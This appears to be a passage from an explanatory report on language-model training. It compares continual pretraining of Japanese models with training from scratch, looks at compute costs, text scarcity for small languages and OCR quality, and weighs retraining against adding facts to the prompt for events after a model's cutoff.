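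The general pattern is plausible, but the line explains only 57% of the variation between models, and the paper's tables contain an exception. By the paper's estimates, Llama 3.1 was trained on 274 billion tokens of Japanese, so Swallow's makers less than doubled the amount, yet the score rose by 27 points. Sarashina2.2 3B, a Japanese model trained from scratch, had nearly twice as much Japanese training as Swallow by the same measure and scored slightly lower, at 67. Perhaps Llama's corpus contained less Japanese than estimated, or Swallow's makers chose better text.

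A team that downloads Llama gets its general abilities without doing the computing that produced them. Training Swallow on its added Japanese text took about a quarter of the computing that Sarashina needed for its Japanese text alone. Continual pretraining can therefore save that team a lot of computing, even if it doesn't reduce the total used by the team and Llama's developer together.

For smaller languages, the shortage of text may matter more than the price of computing. Japanese makes up about 4% of Common Crawl, so a developer can find another hundred billion tokens. Chichewa, spoken in Malawi, barely appears in FineWeb, and doubling the supply would require people to write or digitize more text, however large the computing budget.

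These experiments change the language of the corpus without varying who wrote the Japanese text, so they can't show what more writing from farmers or pensioners would do. They also measure what models know about Japan, not what they assume when the prompt doesn't mention a country. The closest evidence on those assumptions comes from Bhatia and colleagues, who changed a model's stance on immigration by changing its post-training examples.

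### Retraining compared with a sentence in the prompt

Changing a model's writing style is cheap. Fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on about 200 period passages cost Underwood and colleagues $29.50, while they put the cost of pretraining GPT-1914 at $1,440. The computing needed for pretraining is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. At the same price per unit of computing, talkie would have cost around $240,000, assuming each model went through its text once.

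Pretraining a small model can take less time than fine-tuning a large one. Fittschen and colleagues needed about four and a half hours on one processor to train a small model from scratch and about eight to fine-tune Llama, because Llama is so much larger, but the small model was less fluent.

Preparing the text can also be a large part of the work. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on text from ordinary scanning software, which misreads many letters, learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI-based scanners make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts, which the training text is meant to exclude.

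Retraining makes little sense for a fact as small as Osei's election. Adding the autumn's web pages to the corpus would contribute only a few pages about Osei, against twelve years of pages about Hale, and retraining might damage an unrelated skill, as happened with ABEJA. A sentence in the prompt requires no retraining and works the same day.

Retraining has an advantage over prompting when nobody knows which corrections the prompt needs. A resident who asks how to get a building permit in Eastmere may not realize that the office has moved or the fee has changed since the model's cutoff, so she won't mention either. A model trained on newer pages can get both right without being told. It also needs fewer corrections in its standing instructions, such as the sentence Anthropic once included about who was president.
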